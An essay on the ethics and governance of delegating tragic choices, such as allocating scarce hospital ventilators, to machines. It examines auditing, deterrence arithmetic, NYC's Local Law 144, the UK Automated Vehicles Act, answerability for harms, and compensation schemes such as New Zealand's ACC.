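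A legislature could apply such exclusions before any assessment begins, as it does with Green's red lines. Criminal sentencing is a good candidate, since the boundary is easy to recognise and courts already employ people to do the work. "Health" is far too broad a category, because excluding it would forbid a machine not only to choose between two patients at the peak of a pandemic but also to decide who gets the earlier appointment for a routine blood test.

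## Periodic review and auditing of the decision to delegate

A prior assessment describes conditions at the start of a delegation. A hospital that was short of ventilators in January may have plenty by June, while its machine may still be deciding who gets one. The director may also have lied in the assessment, and this may come out only when somebody compares the hospital's statements with what happened later. Danaher's answer to both problems is one sentence in the 2023 WIRED version of the argument: "Periodic review and auditing of our decision to outsource would be appropriate." It doesn't specify who should examine what, how often, or with what powers.

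A periodic review is a scheduled reconsideration of whether a delegation should continue, change or end. In an audit, someone other than the delegator examines records and outcomes to check whether the stated grounds for the delegation are true. Without an audit, reviewers would have to rely on what the delegator chose to tell them.

### The model and the decision to use it

Most audits of AI test whether a model is accurate and whether it treats different groups fairly. Danaher's sentence is about the human decision to hand a class of choices to the model. Auditing that decision means checking whether the delegator's reasons were true and whether they still hold, using budgets, purchase orders, minutes and emails as evidence.

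A delegation can pass an audit of the model and fail an audit of the decision to delegate, or the reverse. Suppose the director used a machine's recommendation to avoid answering for closing the unprofitable ward, a closure that no dilemma required. If the machine forecast demand perfectly and treated every group of patients alike, an auditor of the model would find nothing wrong. An honest hospital with a real shortage, by contrast, might buy a system that underestimates women's chances of survival.

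An auditor can check the decision to delegate a tragic choice against settled norms, even when the choice itself has no correct answer. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that the main job of accountability is to verify that people comply with norms, and that it can do this only once the norms are settled. No settled norm determines which of two equally needy patients to treat, but everyone agrees that a hospital that delegates this choice should not invent a shortage or conceal that it profits from the result.

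Lechterman also thinks that accountability requires agreement about who owes an account to whom. The World Bank, for example, answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. A hospital could likewise give its board excellent annual audits and tell its patients nothing. Audit rules should therefore give patients a right to the findings.

### A review cycle

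The review cycle begins with a record specific enough that someone could later prove it false. For example, a hospital would record that it has 12 ventilators, that about 15 patients need one in a typical winter week, that the supplier cannot deliver more before March, and that no manager's bonus depends on which patients are chosen. "Ventilators are scarce" would be too vague. The hospital would also record the software version, the kinds of decisions the software may make, the alternatives it rejected, and who approved the delegation.

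The hospital should file this record with an outside body, because delegators can otherwise lose or replace it. In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of reports on hiring software in New York, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found employers and auditors posting new reports at the same web addresses as the old ones, which erased the old reports. They recommend a central public archive, version numbers for the software, and a requirement to keep earlier reports.

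Permission to delegate should expire on a fixed date unless the delegator proves its case again. If it continued by default, a patients' group would have to collect the evidence for ending it. With an expiry date, the hospital has to collect the evidence for renewing it, just as it had the burden of proof in the prior assessment. The right period depends on how quickly the facts change. Three months might suit a ventilator shortage in a pandemic, while two years might suit a stable shortage of donor kidneys. If the periods are very short, reviewers with too many renewals to consider will probably start approving them by habit.

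Some events should lead to a review before the expiry date, such as the end of the shortage, a major change to the software, a sharp rise in complaints, a new financial interest, or a large shift in which patients the machine favours. The record should define "sharp" and "large" in numbers, or the hospital can decide afterwards that nothing important happened. Letting the machine make a new kind of decision should count as a new delegation and need its own assessment. Otherwise the hospital could gradually widen the permission through routine renewals.

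At each review, auditors should read a random sample of cases and some that they pick because they look suspicious. The size of the sample matters a good deal. Suppose the hospital falsely described 2 per cent of its cases as evenly balanced. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

With a sample of 150, it is about 95 per cent. An auditor may believe a false description, so the chance of catching the hospital is lower than these figures. Someone outside the hospital has to draw the sample, and it should include patients whom staff never entered into the system, because leaving a patient out is an easy way to cheat.

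The examiners need to understand medicine, accounts and software, which probably means a small team. They should also not depend on the hospital for their fees. Pollution control offers good evidence for this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

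Finally, a regulator should have the power to renew, narrow, suspend or withdraw the permission to delegate, because a hospital can easily ignore an auditor who can only make recommendations. The regulator should withdraw the permission from then on if the record was accurate but the shortage has since ended. If the record was false from the start, the hospital should also lose its relief from blame for the machine's past decisions. The record should name a fallback, such as a human panel or a lottery, so that patients are not left waiting while the hospital arranges a replacement.

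### The deterrence condition

An audit can correct an honest mistake, but a devious actor has to expect that cheating will not pay. For someone who compares costs and benefits, this means that

chance of audit × chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose the director gains 100 by passing off an ordinary decision as a tragic one. If regulators audit 10 per cent of delegations and catch half of the pretexts they examine, the director has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty must therefore exceed 2,000, or 20 times the gain, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

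| Chance of audit | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 250 |
| 10% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 20,000 |

Rare audits and careless ones both lower the expected penalty for delegating on a pretext, and a cap on fines can make deterrence impossible. Suppose an organisation gains 100 from such a delegation and auditors catch half of the pretexts they examine. If the law caps the fine at 1,000, regulators must audit more than 20 per cent of delegations to deter cheating. If the cap is 200, the organisation still breaks even when they audit every delegation. Lawmakers usually set a cap without knowing how much a particular organisation stands to gain, and closing a ward may save a hospital far more than any fine in the statute.

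A fine may also hurt the wrong people. When a public hospital pays, the money comes out of patient care, and the director may lose nothing. Dismissal would matter more to the director. Withdrawing the relief from blame is also useful, because the hospital must then answer for the harm itself, a penalty that grows with the number of patients it has wronged.

Very large penalties frighten honest people if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly find bad faith in 5 per cent of the honest hospitals they examine. With a 10 per cent audit rate and a penalty of 2,000, an honest hospital faces an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 10, which could cancel the benefit of delegating. More frequent audits with a proportionally lower penalty do not solve this by themselves. If regulators audit half of all delegations and lower the penalty to 400, deterrence is the same, and an honest hospital's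 expected penalty is still 0.5 × 0.05 × 400 = 10.

If auditors caught 80 per cent of pretexts and wrongly accused only 1 per cent of honest hospitals, a penalty of 1,250 would be enough to deter pretexts at the original audit rate, and an honest hospital's expected penalty would fall to 1.25. Funding skilled auditors may therefore achieve more than a harsher statute. This arithmetic does not apply to people who delegate carelessly or from habit, because they are not weighing the expected penalty. They need audits to correct them, and a penalty mainly gives them a reason to pay attention.

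### Opaque systems and hidden motives

The chance of detection depends on what auditors can see, so audits are hard to reconcile with the opaque systems that Danaher sometimes prefers for tragic choices. A director who wants the machine to favour profitable patients will also prefer an opaque system.

Danaher could reply that auditors don't need to see how a machine weighs one value against another, because they can check the hospital's reasons and the machine's results. He would be right about many pretexts. An auditor who suspects that the hospital invented a shortage needs bed counts and purchase orders, not the software. Auditors can also test an opaque machine by entering the same patient twice, changing only the insurance, and seeing whether the patient's place in the queue changes.

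That test fails if the machine infers a patient's insurance from something else, such as a home address. Auditors then have to look for a pattern in the results, which takes many cases. Suppose they collect pairs of patients with equal claims, one well insured and the other not. If the machine picks the insured patient in 12 of 20 pairs, this is weak evidence of bias, because with even odds chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four. Chance would produce at least 120 in 200 pairs only about three times in a thousand, but a small hospital may not see 200 such pairs in a decade.

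Even a clear pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as insured patients being healthier. An auditor who can read the system could check whether health or address made the difference, but if the system is opaque, the auditor may never be able to refute that explanation. So the reply works well against lies about why the hospital delegated, but less well against a preference hidden inside the machine.

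Letting auditors read what others cannot would help. Danaher's reason for opacity is that some people would suffer from seeing the trade-offs, but an auditor who studies them in confidence is not the one choosing between patients. This access would solve the problem when a supplier keeps a readable method secret, as SAS did in Houston, but not when even a system's programmers cannot explain it, a case Danaher also has in mind. A hospital that picks an unexplainable system when a readable one performs about as well has given up evidence of its good faith. If an audit is then inconclusive, it seems fair for the hospital to lose permission to delegate.

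### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to do anything about a disparity.

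This is an audit of a model, and it does not require anyone to ask why the employer handed the screening to a machine or whether the employer's reasons were true. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders cannot check how much weight a manager gave to a score.

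Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers obeyed. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, and some notices may reach candidates only after they apply, so the true figures could be higher.

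The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law. A company with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell compliance from violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed its tool was not covered.

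Some companies probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that publishing could cost a company with a biased tool more than a fine would. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, for a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, whereas a published disparity could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more.

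Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because each audit reports many ratios, but it is less reassuring. A few audits used worthless data, consisting of invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Employers may pool their data with those of other companies that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or nothing from its own hiring. Auditors of small hospitals would face the same problem if they pooled cases to get a large enough sample.

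Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem, affecting 83 per cent of the audits. Suppose that another 25 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the success rate for women would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If all were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

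The yearly renewal was also unreliable. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In 86 per cent of the audits, they also could not find the date the employer began using the tool. An expiry date has little effect if no regulator knows when a delegation started or notices when it lapses.

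DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

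These figures are enough to apply the deterrence condition roughly. If the Comptroller's staff were right about all 17 violations, the department detected about one in 17. Suppose, generously, that it examined 10 per cent of employers each year. Even with the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $547,500 × 0.1 × 1/17, or about $3,200 a year, which is very little for a company that uses software to screen thousands of applicants.

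The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and another in part. However, Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Few complaints are poor evidence of compliance when most callers cannot get through and most candidates do not know that a machine scored them.

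Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner early in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. However, City & State New York (2026) reports that a follow-up audit found only modest progress in three years and no complete inventory of the AI that the city's own agencies use.

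Local Law 144 did change some decisions to delegate. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this did any good depends on which employers stopped, because a cautious company with a fair tool may well worry more about publicity than a reckless company with a biased one.

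New York's experience is a strong argument against letting those who delegate tragic choices decide whether the audit rules cover them. A hospital should be relieved of blame only if it registered the delegation first. A hospital that stayed silent would then remain open to blame, whereas in New York an employer that stays silent usually loses nothing.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links relief from blame to official approval. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept continuing responsibility for how it drives. The government must then monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but must still have insurance and take over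 when the car gives a proper warning.

The immunity protects users from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The company answers for the driving, so the immunity doesn't create the kind of gap that Danaher defends. But a hospital regulator could copy the structure by freeing doctors from blame for the machine's allocations only while the hospital held a current authorisation. Doctors would then have their own reasons to make sure the hospital kept its records in order.

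Driving is easier to audit than a tragic choice. Most people agree that a car should obey traffic rules and avoid pedestrians, so inspectors can compare its behaviour with the kind of settled norms that Lechterman says accountability needs. The Act also does not require owners to explain why they let the car drive. This makes sense, since owners rarely have anything to hide about that decision, but it means the Act provides no model for detecting pretexts.

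There is also little experience of how it works, because the government is still implementing it. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to finish in the second half of 2027. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport industry association, shows that the safety principles for authorising and monitoring vehicles were still a draft in September 2026. By then Wayve and Uber had launched a self-driving taxi service in London, but under human supervision, according to Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026).

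Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duty falls on the companies that build these models, so the law would not require a hospital to justify using one to allocate beds.

### Why reviews tend to renew what exists

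Even an honest reviewer with full powers will usually renew a delegation, because the human alternative gets worse while the machine is in use. Staff leave or forget how to do the work, and other systems come to depend on the machine.

Skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also concerns the ability to see something on a screen, and people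 might lose moral judgement faster, more slowly or not at all.

The loss of skill changes the result of a review even if the reviewers make no mistake. Suppose a hospital has dismissed its allocation panel and would have to spend 60 units to rebuild it. If each review covers the next three years, bringing the panel back is worthwhile only if it would outperform the machine by more than 20 units a year. The reviewers would therefore be right to renew a machine that was 15 units a year worse than the old panel. If the hospital instead spent 4 units a year to keep some staff in practice, and this cut the cost of rebuilding to 15, the panel would need an advantage of only 5 units a year. Whether that yearly spending is worthwhile depends on how likely the machine is to go wrong.

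A hospital can make the delegation easier to reverse in other ways. Its contract can require the supplier to provide the hospital's data in a format that other systems can read. The hospital can keep the panel's written procedures. Before each renewal, it can run for a few days without the machine. If the staff cannot manage, the reviewers learn that the delegation is no longer reversible, even if it was originally recorded as reversible.

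Deciding which cases people should keep is harder. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University (not the Green who studied human oversight), compares moral skill to flying. Airlines could automate a whole flight, but they use the autopilot for the uneventful parts and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, because those require the most skill. Green thinks morality is similar, in that people can handle most of it without much thought but need their skills for the difficult cases.

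Danaher's proposal reverses this arrangement, because the tragic choices he would give to machines are among the hardest that people face. A hospital that followed it would leave its doctors to practise on the easy decisions. Danaher advises keeping some hard choices for practice, but somebody may be unfairly blamed for each one the doctors keep.

Pilots use flight simulators to help maintain their skills. Similarly, a panel of doctors could meet every month to decide past cases with the names removed, argue about them, and compare their answers with the machine's. These decisions wouldn't affect patients, so nobody would have to take the blame for a death. This practice would probably preserve the doctors' ability to weigh competing claims, though perhaps not their ability to do it with a frightened family waiting outside. To preserve that ability, the hospital might have to let the panel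 decide a small random share of real cases, which would also give reviewers an up-to-date human standard for judging the machine.

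## What the delegator still owes

A hospital could free its doctors from blame for a machine's choice of patient and still have to justify using the machine, explain the result to the family, correct what went wrong and make sure someone pays for the harm. The more of these duties it keeps, the less a devious actor gains by delegating. When the hospital director stood to gain 100 from a pretext and had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, only a penalty above 2,000 would deter him. If the remaining duties reduce that gain by 70, to 30, a penalty above 600 is enough.

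### Di Nucci's hospital managers

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further in his 2021 book *The Control Paradox*, arguing that people who delegate lose none of their responsibility for the result. Danaher illustrates the argument with a team of managers who let a machine divide a hospital's money among treatments for different illnesses, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. He accepts that delegation can make other people responsible too, such as a manufacturer whose software was faulty, but he holds that the managers remain just as responsible because they chose to use the machine.

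Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, illustrate Di Nucci's view with the example of clinicians who use AI to run a lottery for scarce resources, with the odds weighted for fairness. On his view, the clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board with the same weights. This is convincing because the clinicians set the odds and the machine only made the draw.

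The argument is less convincing when the machine supplies the judgement. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient later dies of the cancer. The radiologist was deciding whether to trust the machine or himself, and he had good reason to trust the machine. He wasn't delegating the work of carrying out a decision he had already made.

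Di Nucci wants hospitals to keep using machines. In an interview with DataEthics, he favours letting machines do what they do best as long as people keep "meaningful human control". He thinks such control requires being able to reconstruct and explain every step of an algorithm. But if he is right about responsibility, delegating does not relieve the managers of blame.

Danaher agrees that delegators can be held responsible for the decision to delegate, but he gives three reasons for thinking that this does not make them equally responsible for the outcome. First, the two decisions are morally distinct. Managers may have excellent or poor grounds for using a machine, regardless of how well it divides the money. Second, anyone who understands how tragic these choices are should be reluctant to heap blame on the people who delegate them. Third, nobody should have been blamed for a tragic outcome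 even without delegation. Di Nucci's comparison assumes that the managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher denies this for tragic choices, and notes that most of Di Nucci's examples are more straightforward.

The denial is Danaher's best reply, but it does not refute Di Nucci's principle. If the managers deserve no blame whether they delegate or not, delegating has not removed any. A doctor who personally chose between two dying patients would deserve the same leniency, and a hospital could try to secure that leniency without buying a machine. Danaher answers that people blame such doctors anyway, that the doctors feel guilty whatever they do, and that machines might be disruptive enough to break the habit. Experiments on blame give only mixed support to this psychological prediction.

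### When the delegation was in bad faith

Two of these replies are no use to the director who blames a machine for closing the unprofitable ward, because the closure was not a tragic choice.

Delegating a decision is still a separate act from making it, so people can blame the director for delegating on a pretext, even if nobody could have predicted what the machine would recommend. The director also can't use this distinction to disown the closure, just as a farmer who bribed an arbitrator couldn't disown the award.

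Some cases are mixed. Suppose a hospital with a genuine shortage picks a system because it favours insured patients. An uninsured patient's family can blame the hospital for biasing the choice, even if the patient might have lost a fair draw, but not for the shortage.

### Justifying the decision and explaining the outcome

The duty to justify the decision to delegate is the easiest to defend, because no responsibility gap affects it. The managers knew what they were handing over and could have refused. Lang and colleagues add that a hospital that adopts an opaque system chooses a kind of ignorance, since it knows the system will make mistakes but not where or why. A hospital that relies on its doctors alone accepts human bias and error instead. No hospital can be expected to avoid mistakes altogether, but it should be able to say why it preferred one kind to the other. It owes this justification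 both to a family harmed by the choice and to the regulator who approved it.

Settling who should explain a particular outcome is harder when a dozen people contributed to it and none was at fault. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, proposes that one of them can volunteer. He first rejects Champagne and Tonkens' idea that a senior officer could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. He argues that blame requires fault, so officers who have done nothing wrong cannot become blameworthy by accepting blame, just as people cannot become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. Officers who have done wrong are already blameworthy. Courts do convict some people of crimes without proof of fault, but mostly for lesser offences that carry little stigma, unlike the killing of surrendering soldiers.

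Kiener thinks, however, that people can make themselves answerable, and he compares this to promising. Following the philosopher David Owens, he holds that a promise is valuable partly because it gives the other person control over an obligation, which they can insist on or waive. A manager who tells a bereaved family "I will answer for this" gives them similar control. They can demand an explanation, an apology and steps to prevent a repetition, or they can let the matter rest. Kiener says that a manager who did not take responsibility could express regret but not properly apologise.

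Unlike Champagne and Tonkens' officer, the manager can take responsibility after the harm has happened. But only people who helped develop or use the system can do this. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the family or draw attention away from those who ought to come forward.

Kiener admits that perhaps nobody will volunteer to answer for the harm. He thinks people are sometimes obliged to, when the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully answer for it. He would also let institutions require people in certain jobs to be answerable, which he considers fairer than punishing people who are not at fault, because giving an explanation is a much lighter burden. This requirement is essential for dealing with devious actors, who are the least likely to volunteer. A regulator could require the hospital to name the answerable person before the machine makes its first decision,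 and to choose someone senior enough to have approved the delegation, since the hospital may well name a junior doctor otherwise.

The machine's opacity is a poor excuse for silence because, as Kiener points out in his paper on the abundance of responsibility, an answer need not be technical. A person who took every precaution can say so, say that the failure was beyond their control, and acknowledge what the family has suffered. Kiener also suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those who contributed most before the others, so a family facing a dozen contributors has a way to decide whom to approach first. But a short, sincere answer is easy to imitate, so the family also needs the audit findings to check it against.

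Answering to families brings back some of the burden that Danaher wants to lift. A doctor who has to explain every death to the relatives may find this nearly as painful as making the choice. So it seems better for the manager who approved the machine to do most of the explaining, since the manager decided under less pressure and can give reasons for the decision.

### Sharing the work of correction

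Lang and colleagues divide these duties in medicine so that no one bears them all. Clinicians and hospitals explain the machine's recommendations and answer for the harm that results. Developers try to anticipate the machine's errors and correct those that occur. The radiologist, for example, would tell the patient that he had relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry. The hospital might help with the family's financial losses, and the developer would use the case to improve the system.

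Correcting mistakes is partly a duty to the people they harmed. In 2012 a New York hospital discharged a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards, and it then introduced new discharge checks. Lang and colleagues see the change as something the hospital owed to the boy and his family, as well as a benefit to later patients. When an opaque system misreads a scan, its developers may never learn why, and they cannot simply instruct it to avoid the same mistake. They can retrain it on its errors and test whether it has improved.

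Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish the responsibility to notice a problem from the responsibility to solve it. A hospital usually can't rewrite its supplier's software, but it can still have a duty to report that the software keeps underestimating some patients' chances. The supplier can then have a duty to act on the report. These duties would make it harder for either to excuse itself by blaming the other.

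Lang and colleagues hold that refusing to take on a share of these duties is wrong but not blameworthy, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. That may be true of an honest doctor, but it is a weak safeguard, because a hospital that refused would also escape blame. They respond to the worry that an apology will invite a lawsuit by arguing that a more accurate system should leave doctors with fewer errors to answer for. This is true on average, but it won't reassure a doctor whose patient has died. The law could help by making the duties a condition of delegating and by stopping courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault.

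### Insurance funds and strict liability

Danaher sees wider use of social insurance funds to compensate victims as an important implication of his argument, but he does not say who would pay into the funds or what they would cover.

In a simple version, every hospital that delegates would pay into the fund, and a family would only have to show that the machine's decision caused their loss. Suppose one decision in 1,000 goes wrong, at an average cost of 200,000. The fund would then need 200 per decision, plus administrative costs.

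It is hard to define "goes wrong" for a tragic choice. When a machine gives the last ventilator to one of two patients and the other dies, one of them would have gone without a ventilator no matter who decided. If the fund paid every family bereaved this way, it would be compensating for harm caused by the shortage rather than by the machine, and it would face up to 1,000 times as many claims. A narrower fund would pay only when the machine failed at something with a right answer, for example by confusing two patients' records.

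The main alternative is strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, as when the law holds parents liable for damage their children do. Custers and colleagues identify three grounds for liability: the party was at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefited from the activity. A hospital that saves money by delegating meets the third even if it could not have prevented the harm.

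The rules on defective products are poorly suited to tragic choices. Custers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that lands automatically to avoid colliding with a passenger aircraft. If the landing causes damage, it is hard to call the drone defective, because it did what it was supposed to do. The same is true of a machine that chooses between two equally needy patients. A strict rule for tragic choices would therefore have to make the hospital pay because it used the machine, whether or not the machine was defective.

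| | Liability for fault | Strict liability | Insurance fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the family must show | Harm, its cause and someone's fault | Harm and its cause | Harm and its cause |
| Who pays | The party at fault | The party the law names, such as the hospital | All contributors together |
| If nobody was at fault | No payment | The hospital pays | The fund pays |
| If the hospital is bankrupt | Perhaps no payment | Perhaps no payment, unless it was insured | The fund pays |
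| What carelessness costs the hospital | A lot, if the family can prove it | A lot | Little, unless contributions follow its record |

Strict liability can spare the doctors, since the hospital pays and no individual has to be judged blameworthy. Custers and colleagues would go further and presume that everyone involved in a technology is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. They acknowledge that such rules might discourage innovation. Cautious hospitals might also avoid delegating choices that a machine would have handled well.

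### New Zealand's accident compensation

New Zealand has run a no-fault injury scheme for more than 50 years. According to a University of Auckland briefing, its defining features are that it covers all personal injuries 24 hours a day, regardless of fault, and that injured people lose the right to sue for damages. It covers injuries at home, at work, on the road and from medical treatment, according to the Actuaries Institute. Courts can still award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. No other country has fully adopted the scheme's radical features.

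The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, runs the scheme. In the year to June 2025, ACC accepted more than 2.1 million new claims, spent NZ$5 billion on treatment and rehabilitation, and paid NZ$3 billion in compensation, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The money comes from levies, government funding and investments. Under ACC's *Service Agreement 2025 2026*, the scheme has five accounts for injuries in different circumstances, and none may subsidise another.

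ACC's finances have been unstable. A surplus of NZ$911 million turned into a deficit of NZ$7.2 billion in 2023/24, mostly because ACC added NZ$8.7 billion to its estimate of what existing claims would eventually cost. RNZ's *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit* (2024) reports that ACC blamed court decisions that widened its cover, higher costs, more claims and worse rehabilitation results. The deficit fell to NZ$1.5 billion the next year, but the annual report also shows a shortfall of NZ$13.8 billion in the scheme's reserves. The accounts for work and motor vehicle injuries were above their funding targets, while those for earners' other injuries and for people who pay no levy were below.

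These figures look worse than they are because they depend on forecasts of care that may last for decades. A legal expert told the NZ Herald that the balance goes up and down with every recalculation. By March 2026 the deficit for the financial year so far was only NZ$62 million, according to ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026), which credits better rehabilitation and tighter cost control. "Sensitive Claims", which concern mental injury after sexual abuse or assault, remained a source of pressure. Bolivar, in *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*, points out that employers cannot influence these claims, although the next round of levies will reflect them.

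A fund for delegated decisions could have the same problem. Courts would have to decide which losses a machine had caused, and each generous ruling would increase the amount paid by hospitals that had nothing to do with the case.

The New Zealand scheme would also exclude most of the harms discussed here. It covers personal injury, so it would pay nothing to a family that a machine had wrongly refused financial aid. The Accident Compensation Act 2001 also excludes medical treatment injuries caused solely by a decision about allocating resources, which is the kind of decision Danaher would delegate. The scheme shows that a country can compensate millions of injured people without finding anyone at fault, but a fund for tragic choices would need different rules.

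### Careless delegators and other people's money

A pooled fund lets careless delegators pass on their costs. Suppose 100 hospitals contribute equally. Each can spend 200,000 a year testing its machine, which prevents 500,000 in harm. A hospital that skips the tests saves 200,000, and its extra claims raise its own contribution by only 5,000, because the other 99 hospitals pay the rest. If all 100 skip them, each saves 200,000 and pays 500,000 more. Under strict liability, a hospital would pay the whole 500,000 itself and so have good reason to test.

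The University of Auckland briefing discusses whether the New Zealand scheme's safety incentives are working. Sir Owen Woodhouse, who led the royal commission behind the scheme, ranked preventing accidents above rehabilitation and compensation, so a fund that paid victims promptly but made hospitals careless would fail by his standard.

One remedy is to base each delegator's contributions on its claims record. In the example, testing becomes worthwhile once a hospital pays about 40 per cent of the cost of its own claims, and the pool can still share the rest. New Zealand already does something similar for employers. Tacalakes, a business website, reports that industries with high claim rates, such as construction and forestry, pay higher levies. It also reports that in April 2026 ACC revised how it adjusts levies for past claims, and that ACC abolished a discount for businesses without claims.

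However, claims records are unreliable for small organisations. Suppose a careful hospital has a 10 per cent chance of a serious claim each year and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance. Over three years, 27 per cent of the careful hospitals will have at least one claim, while 51 per cent of the careless ones will have none. A hospital can also improve its record by discouraging patients from claiming. The fund should therefore base part of its charge on what it can inspect directly, such as whether the hospital tested the system, kept proper records and acted on earlier complaints.

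Higher contributions will not deter a director who gains more from a pretext than the hospital pays into the fund. In such cases, the fund could compensate the family at once and then recover the money from whoever acted in bad faith. It would be better able to recover the money than the family, because it could afford lawyers and would receive claims from many hospitals, which might reveal a pattern that no single family could detect.

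The fund would still have to prove bad faith. If it succeeded in only one case in four and recovered no more than it had paid out, a hospital acting in bad faith would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused. The law could let the fund claim several times its payment, or require a hospital whose original record was missing or false to prove its good faith. If the hospital is public, the fund should also be able to pursue its director personally.

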